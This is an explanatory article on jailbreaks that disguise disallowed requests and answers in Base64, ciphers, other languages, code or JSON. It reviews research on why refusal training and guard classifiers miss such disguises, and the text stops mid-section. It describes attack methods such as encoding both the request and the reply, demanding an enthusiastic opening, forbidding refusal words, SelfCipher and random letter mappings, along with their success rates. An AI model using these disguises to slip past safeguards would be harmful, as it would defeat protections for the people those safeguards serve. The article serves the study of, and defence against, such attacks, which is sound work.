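# Hiding disallowed requests and answers from AI safeguards in code, ciphers, languages and data formats

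## Requests, representations and safeguards

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that write text in reply to text. Their developers try to stop them from helping with things such as weapons and fraud, and the models usually refuse such requests in plain English. The same requests have sometimes worked when written in Base64, a cipher or Zulu, or presented as a half-written program. These tricks are a type of *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce content its safeguards are meant to withhold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, includes requests in Morse code and Swahili as examples. According to the report, many current models resist most of the known methods, but people keep finding new ones.

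### One request in six forms

A message's *representation* is the form in which someone writes it. A harmless question, for example, can have very different representations that all keep the same meaning.

| Representation | The request | Contains "bread"? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English | How do I bake bread? | Yes |
| Encoding (Base64) | `SG93IGRvIEkgYmFrZSBicmVhZD8=` | No |
| Cipher (letters moved three places) | Krz gr L ednh euhdg? | No |
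| Another language (Swahili) | Ninawezaje kuoka mkate? | No |
| Program code (Python) | `def bake_bread():  # return the steps in order` | Yes, inside a longer name |
| Data format (JSON) | `{"want": "instructions", "topic": "baking bread"}` | Yes |

An *encoding* is a public, reversible rule for rewriting text. Base64 lets computers send any kind of data through text-only channels. It takes three bytes at a time, divides their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters, so that "How" becomes `SG93`. Anyone who recognises Base64 can decode it. A *cipher* is also reversible, but it depends on a key or a chosen mapping of letters or words. Here the key is the number three, and the spaces, capitals and question mark stay the same.

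Translation has no such mechanical rule. It keeps the meaning and replaces nearly everything else. Code and data formats keep most of the words but change how they are used, so that a question becomes a function whose body is still to be written, or a pair of labelled fields.

The crudest safeguard is a keyword filter, a list of forbidden strings. A filter for "bread" finds three of the six versions. If it looks only for whole words, it may well miss the Python version too, because text-matching tools commonly treat the underscore as a letter. A filter for the phrase "bake bread" finds only the plain English. Someone could add "mkate" to the list, and then the word for bread in every other language. Base64 is harder to filter because it encodes text in blocks of three bytes, so the result for a word depends on its position in the sentence. Encoding "bread" alone gives `YnJlYWQ=`, which appears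 nowhere in the table.

### How a model receives text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into *tokens*, which can be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token in English averages about four characters, and "red", "Red" and "red" with a space before it can all be different tokens.

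Most current models use byte-pair encoding, which is described in *Broken Tokens?* (2025). The tokenizer's builders split a large body of text into bytes, merge the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeat the merging step. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text, so common words stay whole and rare strings are split into pieces. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* (2022) gives the example "tiktoken is great!", which becomes six tokens. The unfamiliar name is split into "t", "ik" and "token", while "is", "great" and the exclamation mark are one token each.

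"How do I bake bread?" should make six tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The ciphered version contains no common words, so the tokenizer has to build it from shorter pieces. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, ran a 613-character English passage through the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and counted 128 tokens. After a three-place letter shift, the passage took 294. At that rate the ciphered bread question would need nine or ten. They also found that a cut-off of 2.92 characters per token separated Base64 from ordinary English prompts more than 99% of the time, which suggests ten tokens or more for the 28-character Base64 version in the table. The Python and JSON versions should mostly yield familiar words with brackets and quotation marks in between. Other scripts can take many tokens. The tokenizer of GPT-2, an early model, splits a three-character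 Chinese greeting into six.

Two messages with the same meaning can reach a model as token sequences that have almost nothing in common. A capable model has still learned to connect them from the translations, code and encoded strings in its training data. *Broken Tokens?* found that models are also robust to text split into tokens in unusual ways. A safeguard needs the same connections but may not have learned them.

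### Refusal training and guard classifiers

Developers first train a model to predict text from an enormous collection, then train it further on demonstrations and on ratings of its answers. *Refusal training* is the part of this later stage that teaches the model to decline harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that traditional refusal training teaches the model to infer the user's intent from the prompt, then either comply fully or refuse outright. The paper, by OpenAI researchers, calls the result brittle. It gives the example of two prompts that seek the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally phrased prompt and refused the one that sounded a little more dangerous. Both prompts were in plain English, so wording alone was enough to change the model's response.

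OpenAI changed the method for GPT-5, released in August 2025. During training, one score *s* between 0 and 1 rates how far an answer keeps to the safety policy, another score *h* between 0 and 1 rates how helpful it is, and the reward is their product:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A thoroughly unsafe answer has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it would be, while a safe but useless one gets little. The model gets the most reward by answering fully where that is allowed and otherwise by offering general guidance or explaining its refusal well. Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training and found that the newer method improved safety on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. This method could help with disguised requests because it is based on what the answer contains and relies less on how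 the request sounds. But the roughly 9,000 test prompts came from ChatGPT traffic, and the results are grouped by intent rather than representation, so it is unclear how well the method carries over to requests in ciphers or Zulu.

A *guard classifier* is a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much-copied one, Meta's Llama Guard, which is a language model fine-tuned to sort another model's input and output into categories that the operator specifies. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for cases on which reasonable policies differ (*Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from the company Astroware AI, presents a guard that reads only requests and comes in two small sizes, 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. Small guards are attractive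 because a guard has to check every message, and each check takes computing time. But they also tend to contain less knowledge than the models they protect.

A guard can miss a harmful request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). A guard that relies on alarming vocabulary will catch many harmful requests, but it will also block harmless requests from historians, nurses and security engineers who need the same words.

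### Where a safeguard can act

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a system's inputs, outputs, chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning a model writes before it answers) and internal states as the things a monitor can watch. It describes monitoring and intervention as nearly universal among the most advanced systems, though their rigour varies.

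A check on the input examines the message as the user typed it, including any Base64. It can stop a request before the main model runs, but it has to interpret the text without that model's help. Refusal training acts within the main model, where developers can also add a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes such a probe on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that resisted attacks almost as well as separate guard models. Unlike a separate input guard, a probe can use whatever the main model has worked out about a strange-looking message. A check on the output examines the answer, and the system can then replace a harmful one with a standard refusal.

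To succeed, an attack has to get past every layer of protection. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a jailbreak of a guarded system as successful only if the guard allows the exchange and the model still produces content that a judge rates as harmful. The usual measure, the *attack success rate*, follows from this definition. It is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful, which differs from the share of attempts that get past the guard. Suppose a guard lets through 60 of 100 disguised requests, and the main model refuses 40 of those, misunderstands 10 and answers the last 10 harmfully. The guard has failed 60% of the time, but the attack success rate is 10%. The rate also depends heavily on who judges the answers and which requests are tested.

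### Two conditions for a successful disguise

An attack that changes how a message is represented works only if the main model can read the new representation well enough to act on it and the safeguard fails to respond to what the message means.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) illustrates the first condition. It tested the models of the day on 32 harmful requests, in plain English and in various disguises. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow Base64. When both the request and the reply were to be in Base64, 91% of its replies were unclear, meaning that it had misunderstood or wandered off the subject. The more capable GPT-4 could follow Base64, and gave on-topic answers to 34% of the requests, against 3% in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here simply because it usually could not understand the disguised requests. Both models are long out of date, but the pattern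 is a general worry because safeguards have to cover each new representation that a model learns to read.

A safeguard can fail to respond to the meaning of a message for different reasons. A guard that never learned Base64 cannot decode a message written in it, and Wei and colleagues warned that filtering by a less capable model is weak for this reason. The main model can understand the message and still fail to refuse if its abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover. This is known as *mismatched generalization*.

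### Hiding the request and hiding the answer

The disguise can cover the user's request, the model's answer, or both. If someone asks for the bread recipe in Swahili and gets it in English, a check on the output can still read the recipe. If someone asks in plain English for a recipe in Base64, the input check can read the request, but the output check receives only encoded text. Having the model disguise its answer so that a check on the output misses it is called *output obfuscation*. The main model then has to write the representation as well as read it, and a mistake in the middle of a long encoded answer can spoil what follows.

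If a system checks both requests and replies, disguising only one leaves the other readable. Even without an outside check, the two disguises affect the model differently. Wei and colleagues tested them separately on GPT-4. Encoding only the request got answers to 9% of the harmful prompts, encoding only the reply got 6%, and encoding both got the 34% above. With 32 prompts, 9% is three answers and 6% is two, so that difference means little. The increase from encoding both is harder to attribute to chance. They explain it by suggesting that the part of an answer a model has already written influences whether it goes on to refuse, and that an encoded opening makes a refusal less likely. If they are right, disguising the reply can weaken the model's own refusals as well as hide the answer from an outside check.

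### Why not block everything that looks encoded?

The two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A system that rejects all Base64 defeats a Base64 attack without understanding it, and strange-looking text takes little computation to detect. Zychlinski and Kainan propose counting characters per token, because tokenizers break encoded text into many short pieces. They tested the method on about 120,000 prompts, made up of some 20,000 English prompts and five rewritten copies of each. Using GPT-4o's tokenizer, it told ordinary text from disguised text with 99.8% accuracy. However, it detects only disguise, so it would flag the bread question in Base64 as readily as a request for a weapon. The simple count failed on Chinese and Arabic, and they had to add a second tokenizer to tell those scripts from scrambled English.

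Many people send such text for ordinary reasons. Programmers routinely paste in JSON, code and encoded data, and OpenAI's *Counting tokens* tells developers that they may supply images as Base64. Students get ciphers as homework, and multilingual users write in the language that suits them. The Decoder reported from Anthropic's data for February 2026 that coding was the top use of Claude.ai, at 35%, and PPC Land, citing the same data, put coursework at 12% of conversations. For ChatGPT, National Review's summary of a 2025 study by OpenAI and Harvard economists put programming at 4.2% of messages and tutoring or teaching at about 10%. These are shares of activities, not of encoded messages, so they give only a rough idea of how many people a blanket ban would affect, though a ban on code and JSON as well as Base64 would clearly affect a great many.

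A guard can also learn this sort of ban by accident. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers at first translated only the harmful training examples into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. The developers then added harmless examples in every language. They also applied the same encodings, JSON wrappers and code blocks to both harmful and harmless English prompts, so that the wrapping would not predict the label. Over 210,000 records in the source pool have been changed in such ways. The stated aim was to make the guard familiar with common disguises, not to teach it to decode whatever it meets. The model that checked the quality of the training data could not read the encoded batches, so it had to skip them.

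## Why refusal training can fail on unfamiliar representations

The main model, like a guard, learns what to refuse from examples, and nobody can write examples in every representation it can read. Wei and colleagues based their explanation of jailbreaks on this gap. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns Base64, Morse code and many languages. Later it learns to follow instructions, and this ability carries over to all these kinds of text, so a capable model will act on a Base64 request for a bread recipe even if no trainer ever gave it one. Refusal training uses fewer and less varied examples, mostly in natural language. If refusing carries over less widely than following instructions does, the model will understand some requests and answer them without regard to safety, a failure called mismatched generalization.

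This was a hypothesis, because OpenAI and Anthropic had not published their safety data and the researchers could only assume it contained nothing as unnatural as Base64. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in another setting. Models that imitated a safe teacher learned their training tasks about as well as models that imitated an unsafe one, but the safe behaviour was considerably harder to carry over to new tasks. Those tasks included steering a quadcopter, so the result is at most an analogy for ciphers.

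### Competing objectives

Wei and colleagues described a second way for safety training to fail, which doesn't require disguising the request. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. Suppose a user asks for something harmful and also tells the model to begin its reply enthusiastically. Training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions like the second one, so it complies. In ordinary text, a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model tends to go on to answer the harmful request.

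This got GPT-4 to answer 22% of the 32 harmful requests. When the researchers changed the opening to a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%. Forbidding the usual words of refusal got answers to 25% of the requests, and reversing those rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers got answers to none. The comparisons are small, but they suggest that the particular demands mattered and not just the extra text.

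The two failures need different fixes. If a model answers Base64 requests because its refusal training left out Base64, adding Base64 examples should help, but more examples would not remove a conflict between goals. As an example of such a conflict, Wei and colleagues cite the training objective of InstructGPT, the earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 was based. The objective penalizes moving too far from the pretrained model and rewards predicting ordinary text well, so safety training has to be balanced against both.

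A Base64 attack can draw on both failures, since an encoded reply may work much like the enthusiastic opening.

### Two rates for each representation

The idea becomes more precise with two quantities for each representation *r*:

- *f*(*r*), the share of harmless requests in *r* that the model follows correctly
- *q*(*r*), the share of harmful requests in *r* that it refuses

Mismatched generalization means that *f* is high and *q* is low. If harmful requests are as easy to read as harmless ones and the model refuses only requests it understands, it answers a share *f* − *q* of the harmful requests, which gives a rough attack success rate. The table applies this formula to Base64 with invented numbers.

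| Model | Follows harmless requests (*f*) | Refuses harmful requests (*q*) | Answers harmful requests (*f* − *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Middling | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Strong, refusals carry over | 98% | 94% | 4% |
| Strong, refusals do not carry over | 98% | 40% | 58% |

The weak model is safe only because it cannot read the request. The middling model reads most requests but refuses too few of them. The strong model could be safe or unsafe, and this is the main point of disagreement. The last column would be misleading on its own because the weak model and the safer strong model look almost the same there.

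Some models still in use are poor at reading encoded text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, could not decode Base64, and that none of the models it tested could decode ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet.

A model can also refuse requests it has not understood. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 53% of the harmful requests written in Base64 when no encoded reply was requested, yet it could not answer a harmless question in the same form. A high refusal rate may therefore have nothing to do with recognising harm.

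### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested three models from spring 2023: Anthropic's Claude v1.3, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. Half of the 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. The researchers adapted the other half from Anthropic's red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour so that developers can fix it. The companies had therefore already worked to guard against these kinds of request. A second set of 317 requests, written by GPT-4, tested whether the best attacks would work on new material. The researchers kept only requests that both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 refused in plain form, and did not look at them until they had collected the data.

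They tested 30 methods, including sending the request unaltered, and labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, an on-topic harmful answer, or unclear. They did not grade accuracy, so a useless answer could count as a success. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that each model answered harmfully.

| What the attack changed | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 0% |
| Request in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
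| Reply in Base64 | 6% | 3% |
| Both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Enthusiastic opening demanded | 22% | 0% |
| Words of refusal forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Both in Base64, with both demands | 56% | 66% |
| The same, with further demands on style and content | 94% | 81% |

On the larger set, the combination in the last row got GPT-4 to answer 93% of the requests and Claude to answer 87%. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the attacks worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude.

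These results support mismatched generalization less clearly than the paper suggests. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 still refused 88% of the time and Claude 97%, so their refusals mostly carried over to an encoding that their safety training had supposedly left out. Wei and colleagues concluded that encoding the request mattered more than encoding the reply, but on GPT-4 it produced only one more success, and on Claude encoding the reply worked more often. Success rates rose sharply when the attack encoded both or added competing-objectives pressure. Demanding an enthusiastic opening did not work on Claude by itself, but Base64 combined with both demands worked on two-thirds of the requests. One reading is that Base64 weakened the models' refusals, and that adding a second form of pressure was often enough to overcome them.

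The experiment also measured *f* very poorly. The only harmless control was a single question whose answer was "unicorn". GPT-4 answered correctly with both request and reply in Base64. Claude got it wrong, but it gave on-topic harmful answers to 12 of the 32 requests under the same attack, so it could evidently read a good deal of Base64. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed the question in every Base64 version. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the control tested whether a model could answer, not whether it would refuse. They pair each harmful request with a harmless one in the same encoding.

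Claude's behaviour under role-play attacks, which ask the model to play a character without rules, shows why such pairs matter. The researchers saw evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play. Three of four popular role-play prompts never succeeded, and the fourth succeeded 9% of the time. But Claude also failed the unicorn question under two of the four, so it may have learned to refuse the format whatever the request. The training had not protected it against Base64.

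### Must safety be as capable as the model?

Wei and colleagues concluded from this experiment that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they call *safety-capability parity*. A larger model trained on more text learns to read more representations, but that training does not guarantee that it will refuse disallowed requests written in them. Their evidence was the contrast between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on Base64. Since attackers can combine representations and demands, the number of cases to defend may grow much faster than the number of abilities. Filters weaker than the model cannot keep up, and human reviewers may also need help.

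The claim that scale alone is not enough seems right, but there is little evidence that scale makes matters worse. That evidence comes mainly from comparing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which differed in safety training as well as capability. GPT-4 had new weaknesses but was better protected against some old attacks. The most successful role-play prompt got answers to 97% of the requests from GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% from GPT-4.

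The demand for parity is also ambiguous, because it could cover all of the main model's skills or only decoding. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) found that filters reading only the input could not separate harmful ciphertext from harmless ciphertext, and concluded that such a filter needs to understand encrypted text as well as the main model does. They also suggest transferring the main model's decoding skill to a small specialised filter, which would not have to match the main model at chemistry or programming. A guard doesn't need even this skill for Base64, since a few lines of ordinary software can decode the text first.

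A safeguard may also fail to stop a harmful request that it can read. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found that two guards sometimes passed harmful requests even though the guards' activations carried information about the harm. Better decoding would not fix this, because the guards would need to make better use of information they already had.

### The rival expectation

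Wei and colleagues feared that the danger would grow as models improved, but it might instead shrink. To answer a ciphered question, a model has to work out what it means. It should then be able to recognise a harmful request as it would in English, and refuse it. If so, the danger is greatest for models of middling ability and declines as models get better at reading ciphers.

In 2023 GPT-4 could not reliably follow requests written in ROT13, and 62% of its replies to them were unclear. Wei and colleagues used ROT13 as their example of an ability that a future model might gain. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example in which a later model, o1, has this ability. A user asks in ROT13 for a payment method that the police could not trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message letter by letter, writes it out in English and checks it against OpenAI's policy, then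 refuses.

That is one example, chosen by the company that built the model. The instructions around the ciphered text almost match those in the ROT13 attack that Wei and colleagues published more than a year earlier, so the example does not show how o1 would handle an unknown cipher. OpenAI does report strong generalization to unfamiliar safety problems, and presents the method as a case in which better capabilities improved safety.

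OpenAI first trained o1 to be helpful, then trained it on examples whose reasoning cited the safety policy, and finally used reinforcement learning with a reward model that could see the policy. So o1 was more than a larger model, and Wei and colleagues could fairly reply that OpenAI had brought its safety training up to the level of its capabilities, as they had recommended.

Reasoning without such training can have the reverse effect. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that further training on harmless reasoning problems, such as mathematics and code, raised the share of attacks that succeeded against models from under 5% to between 60% and 95%. The models still recognised that the requests were unsafe. The rival expectation therefore holds only if a model recognises the harm after decoding the text and then acts on that recognition, and the second step can fail even when there is nothing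 to decode.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, take a position in between, arguing that a refusal-trained model has the knowledge to refuse many unfamiliar attacks but does not reliably use it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse, then attacked it in several ways, including SelfCipher, in which the attacker tells the model that they are communicating in a cipher but actually uses ordinary language. With one answer per request, the model did badly. When they drew up to 128 answers and took the best, SelfCipher's success rate fell below 10%.

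This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem. A model that refused at random 2% of the time would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.98¹²⁸) of refusing at least once in 128 independent tries. If the selection always found that refusal, the attack would succeed only about 8% of the time. To show that the model recognises harm, one would also need to know how often it refuses harmless requests in the same form.

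Their theoretical account is more useful here. It borrows an informal bound from research on *domain adaptation*, the problem of making a system trained on one kind of data work on another:

error on unfamiliar requests ≤ error on familiar requests + *d* + *λ*

*d* measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request internally, and *λ* is an error that training cannot remove. More refusal examples in English reduce the first term but may leave *d* large. When *d* is large, refusals can fail but won't necessarily. If a model writes out the decoded text before it answers, as o1 did, it turns an unfamiliar request into a familiar one, which should make *d* smaller.

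Comparing languages gives a rough check, and the results are mixed. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) found a correlation of −0.70, across models and ten languages, between a model's general accuracy in a language and its rate of unsafe answers. The rival expectation predicts this, but models may also have had more safety training in the languages they do well in. There are exceptions to the pattern. English was among the least safe languages for Claude Sonnet, and in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) Llama failed most often in English.

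### An observation that would decide

A decisive test would use several models of increasing capability that had all received the same refusal training, and a cipher invented after that training ended. Each model would get harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones, both in the cipher and in plain English. Under Wei and colleagues' account, *f* should rise with capability while *q* stays well below its level in plain English. Under the rival view, *q* should rise along with *f*, until a model fluent in the cipher refuses harmful requests in it about as often as in English.

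The model would have to refuse harmful requests much more often than harmless ones. If a strong model refused 94% of the harmful requests but also 90% of the harmless ones, it would have learned to refuse enciphered requests in general, and the test would reveal little about whether it recognised harm. Running each model with and without a written chain of thought would also show whether being able to read the cipher is enough for selective refusal or whether the model has to write out the decoded message first.

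Commercial models are poor subjects for such a test because developers usually change the safety training along with the model and seldom publish the data. If a newer model refuses more disallowed requests written in Base64, its refusals may generalize better, or its developer may just have added Base64 examples to the training data.

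## Ciphers, Base64 and altered characters

What a model must do to read disguised text depends on the disguise. For Base64 or Morse code, it only has to recall a rule it learned in pretraining. If the user makes up an alphabet, the model has to learn the rule from the prompt. If the text has been through two ciphers, the model has to undo both in the right order. With altered characters, it has to recognise a word from odd spelling or from its shape on the page. A single success rate for "ciphers" is therefore not very informative, because it averages over these different tasks.

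### Known encodings and CipherChat

ASCII codes give every letter a number, so "bread" becomes `98 114 101 97 100`. In Morse code it is `-... .-. . .- -..`. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such text would get past refusals, using a method called CipherChat. The prompt gave the model the role of a cipher expert, explained the cipher, and showed three harmful exchanges written in it. The harmful request followed in the same cipher, and a program decoded the reply.

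The researchers tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in English and Chinese, with 199 requests in each of 11 areas. GPT-4 judged whether the replies were unsafe, and people checked whether a sample of 50 replies were natural and relevant. A refusal could count as relevant. The table covers the English requests about crime.

| How the request was written | GPT-4, relevant | GPT-4, unsafe | GPT-3.5 Turbo, relevant | GPT-3.5 Turbo, unsafe |
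|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain English with harmful examples | 100% | 1% | 100% | 3.5% |
| ASCII codes | 100% | 68% | 48% | 37% |
| Letters moved three places | 94% | 73% | 0% | – |
| Morse code | 86% | 55% | 0% | – |
| SelfCipher (no real cipher) | 96% | 71% | 100% | 38% |

In the paper, GPT-4 could read more of the ciphers than GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave more unsafe answers. But Anthropic's Claude 2 gave relevant replies to 96% of the requests in ASCII codes, and none of those replies were unsafe. Even in 2023, then, a model could read an encoding well and still refuse harmful requests written in it.

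### What SelfCipher implies about the cause

SelfCipher, in the last row of the table, keeps the role and the harmful examples but has no encoded text. Yuan and colleagues found that it beat the real ciphers in almost all cases. For crime requests, however, it came first in only two of the four combinations of model and language, and a real cipher was slightly ahead in the other two. Unfamiliar text cannot explain why a prompt in plain English did about as well as any cipher.

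The researchers then changed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. These are GPT-4's unsafe replies to the English crime requests.

| Form of the request | Full prompt | Without the role | With harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII codes | 68% | 58% | 2% |
| Letters moved three places | 73% | 53% | 26% |
| Morse code | 55% | 61% | 40% |
| SelfCipher | 71% | 1% | 1% |

SelfCipher needed both the role and the harmful examples. This looks more like competing objectives than mismatched generalization, since refusing conflicted with continuing the pattern set by the prompt. The prompts for the real ciphers also included the role and harmful examples, so the 55% to 73% in the first column overstates the effect of the ciphers alone.

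The last column gives a better estimate. With harmless examples, the rate in plain English was 1%, so the letter shift added about 25 percentage points and Morse code nearly 40. ASCII codes added almost nothing. GPT-4 also read ASCII codes best and Morse code worst. With only three ciphers, this link between reading ability and refusal could be a coincidence, but it fits the view that refusals improve as a model becomes fluent in a representation.

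Yuan and colleagues suggested instead that models have a "secret cipher" of their own. As evidence, they reported that GPT-4, given the SelfCipher prompt, answered meaningless strings with similar strings, but they did not show that these strings carried any message. They also found that replacing the cipher terms in the role description with "English" cut unsafe replies from 71% to 1%, and that some other terms worked as well as "cipher". This suggests that the wording of the role made GPT-4 less likely to refuse, which could happen without a secret cipher.

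### Where simple encodings stand now

Familiar encodings have become much less effective against the leading commercial models. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 50 harmful requests in Base64. It decoded all of them and gave harmful answers to 10%. Nguyen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Three Minds, One Legend*, found that Base64 never succeeded against OpenAI's o4-mini or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and that ROT13 succeeded at most 3% of the time. In an updated version of their paper, Handa and colleagues also tested GPT-5, and none of their single ciphers worked on it.

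Other models of the same period did far worse. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, answered 53% of the Base64 requests and 46% of the ROT13 requests in tests by Nguyen and colleagues. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports that Base64 requests had limited success against two smaller models, both versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Only about a fifth of the answers scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

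The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of model. When Handa and colleagues repeated their Base64 test on a second set of harmful requests, GPT-4o's rate was 51%, compared with 10% on the first set.

The most recent broad comparison, Niloy and Rahaman's *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), seems at first to contradict this progress. They tested five families of attack on seven models, with 50 prompts per family. The obfuscation family included Base64, ROT13, pig Latin, spaced-out words, prompts that mixed in other languages, and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, as in "br34d".

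| Attack family | Harmful or partly harmful answers, all seven models |
|---|---|
| Obfuscation | 62.3% |
| Hypothetical framing | 53.4% |
| Role play | 14.0% |
| Overriding instructions | 8.0% |
| Direct request | 7.7% |

But the seven models were small open-weight ones of 3 to 14 billion parameters, from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. They are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial models. The 62.3% also includes answers with heavy caveats or little detail. Only 7.1% of the obfuscated prompts, about 25 of 350, got an answer that the judge rated fully harmful.

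Another problem is the judge, Phi-4, which was one of the seven models under test and saw only the first 500 characters of each answer. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. The 60% success rate for obfuscation against Llama-3.1-8B is also doubtful because, as noted earlier, the model cannot decode Base64 or ROT13. The successes probably came from the easier disguises or from answers that Phi-4 misclassified.

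The ranking itself may be sound, since obfuscation accounts for more than half of the roughly 45 fully harmful answers across all five families. Simple disguises still seem to weaken some small models, though much less than the headline figure implies.

### Mappings taught in the prompt

Developers can add Base64 and Morse code to their safety training, but they cannot list every alphabet a user might invent. This hardly mattered in 2023, when Yuan and colleagues found that random letter mappings failed on the models of the time, even with more than ten examples in the prompt. They concluded that models could only use letter ciphers that appeared in their pretraining data.

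Handa and colleagues built CipherBench to test how well models read ciphers. It uses only harmless sentences so that refusals don't affect the results. The test has ten ciphers and 20 sentences, each of which also comes in a version with random characters in place of the real ones. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash together decoded 45% of the texts in common ciphers, 25% in uncommon ones and 16% in ones the researchers had devised or adapted. Base64 was the easiest cipher, with 61% of texts decoded.

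Both models scored about 23 points lower on average on the random characters, evidently because they could not fill gaps by guessing which English words would fit. A model may therefore understand a request without decoding it fully, so the share of perfect decodings can understate its comprehension.

One of the new ciphers replaces whole words and gives the model a list for changing them back. "How do I paint clouds?" could stand for the bread question if the list paired "paint" with "bake" and "clouds" with "bread". The substitution is easy to undo, and the four models in the first version of the paper decoded between 82% and 98% of the harmful requests written this way. They gave harmful answers to between 40% and 88% of them.

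Those rates also depend on a sentence the researchers added to encourage an answer. When the requests were in plain English with that sentence added, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 66% of them, so most of its 88% rate under word substitution may have had little to do with the cipher. Its rate fell to 16% under Base64 because the model could not read the text. The sentence alone never worked on GPT-4o, so that model's 40% rate is better evidence that the disguise mattered.

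Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, generated random mappings automatically. A *bijection* is a one-to-one mapping, so a program can always turn the encoded text back into English. In the prompt, the researchers explained the mapping, gave example translations, and then wrote the harmful request in the new alphabet. They decoded the answers and then used GPT-4o mini to correct small spelling errors.

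They could also adjust the difficulty. One measure, which they call *dispersion*, is the number of letters the mapping changes. If only "a" and "e" trade places, the dispersion is 2 and "bread" becomes "braed", which anyone can read. At 26, every letter changes. A mapping is harder still if it turns letters into multi-digit numbers.

The table shows the attack's success rates on 320 harmful requests. For comparison, the last column gives the share of requests for which at least one of eleven older encodings worked.

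| Model | Random mappings | Any of eleven older encodings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 28% |

People checked the answers that an automatic judge had marked as unsafe, so these are stricter figures than most. However, the attack had between 20 and 40 tries at each request, with a new mapping each time, and counted as successful if one of them worked. If a single try works with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

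1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 88%. The real tries were not independent, because some requests are harder than others, but repeated sampling more than doubled the single-try rate on every model. The 86% figure is still relevant because a determined attacker can keep trying, but it doesn't mean that a typical mapping worked that often.

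### Why success rises and then falls

Huang and colleagues tested letter mappings of varying difficulty on two of the cheaper models, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. When the mapping changed few letters, the models understood the requests and mostly refused them. At moderate difficulty, the models rarely refused and the attack worked best. When the mapping changed nearly every letter, the models produced repetitive nonsense or unhelpful replies, and the attack's success rate fell to zero.

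The two conditions for a successful disguise explain this curve. As a mapping gets harder, *f* and *q* both fall, and the result depends on which falls first. These numbers are invented.

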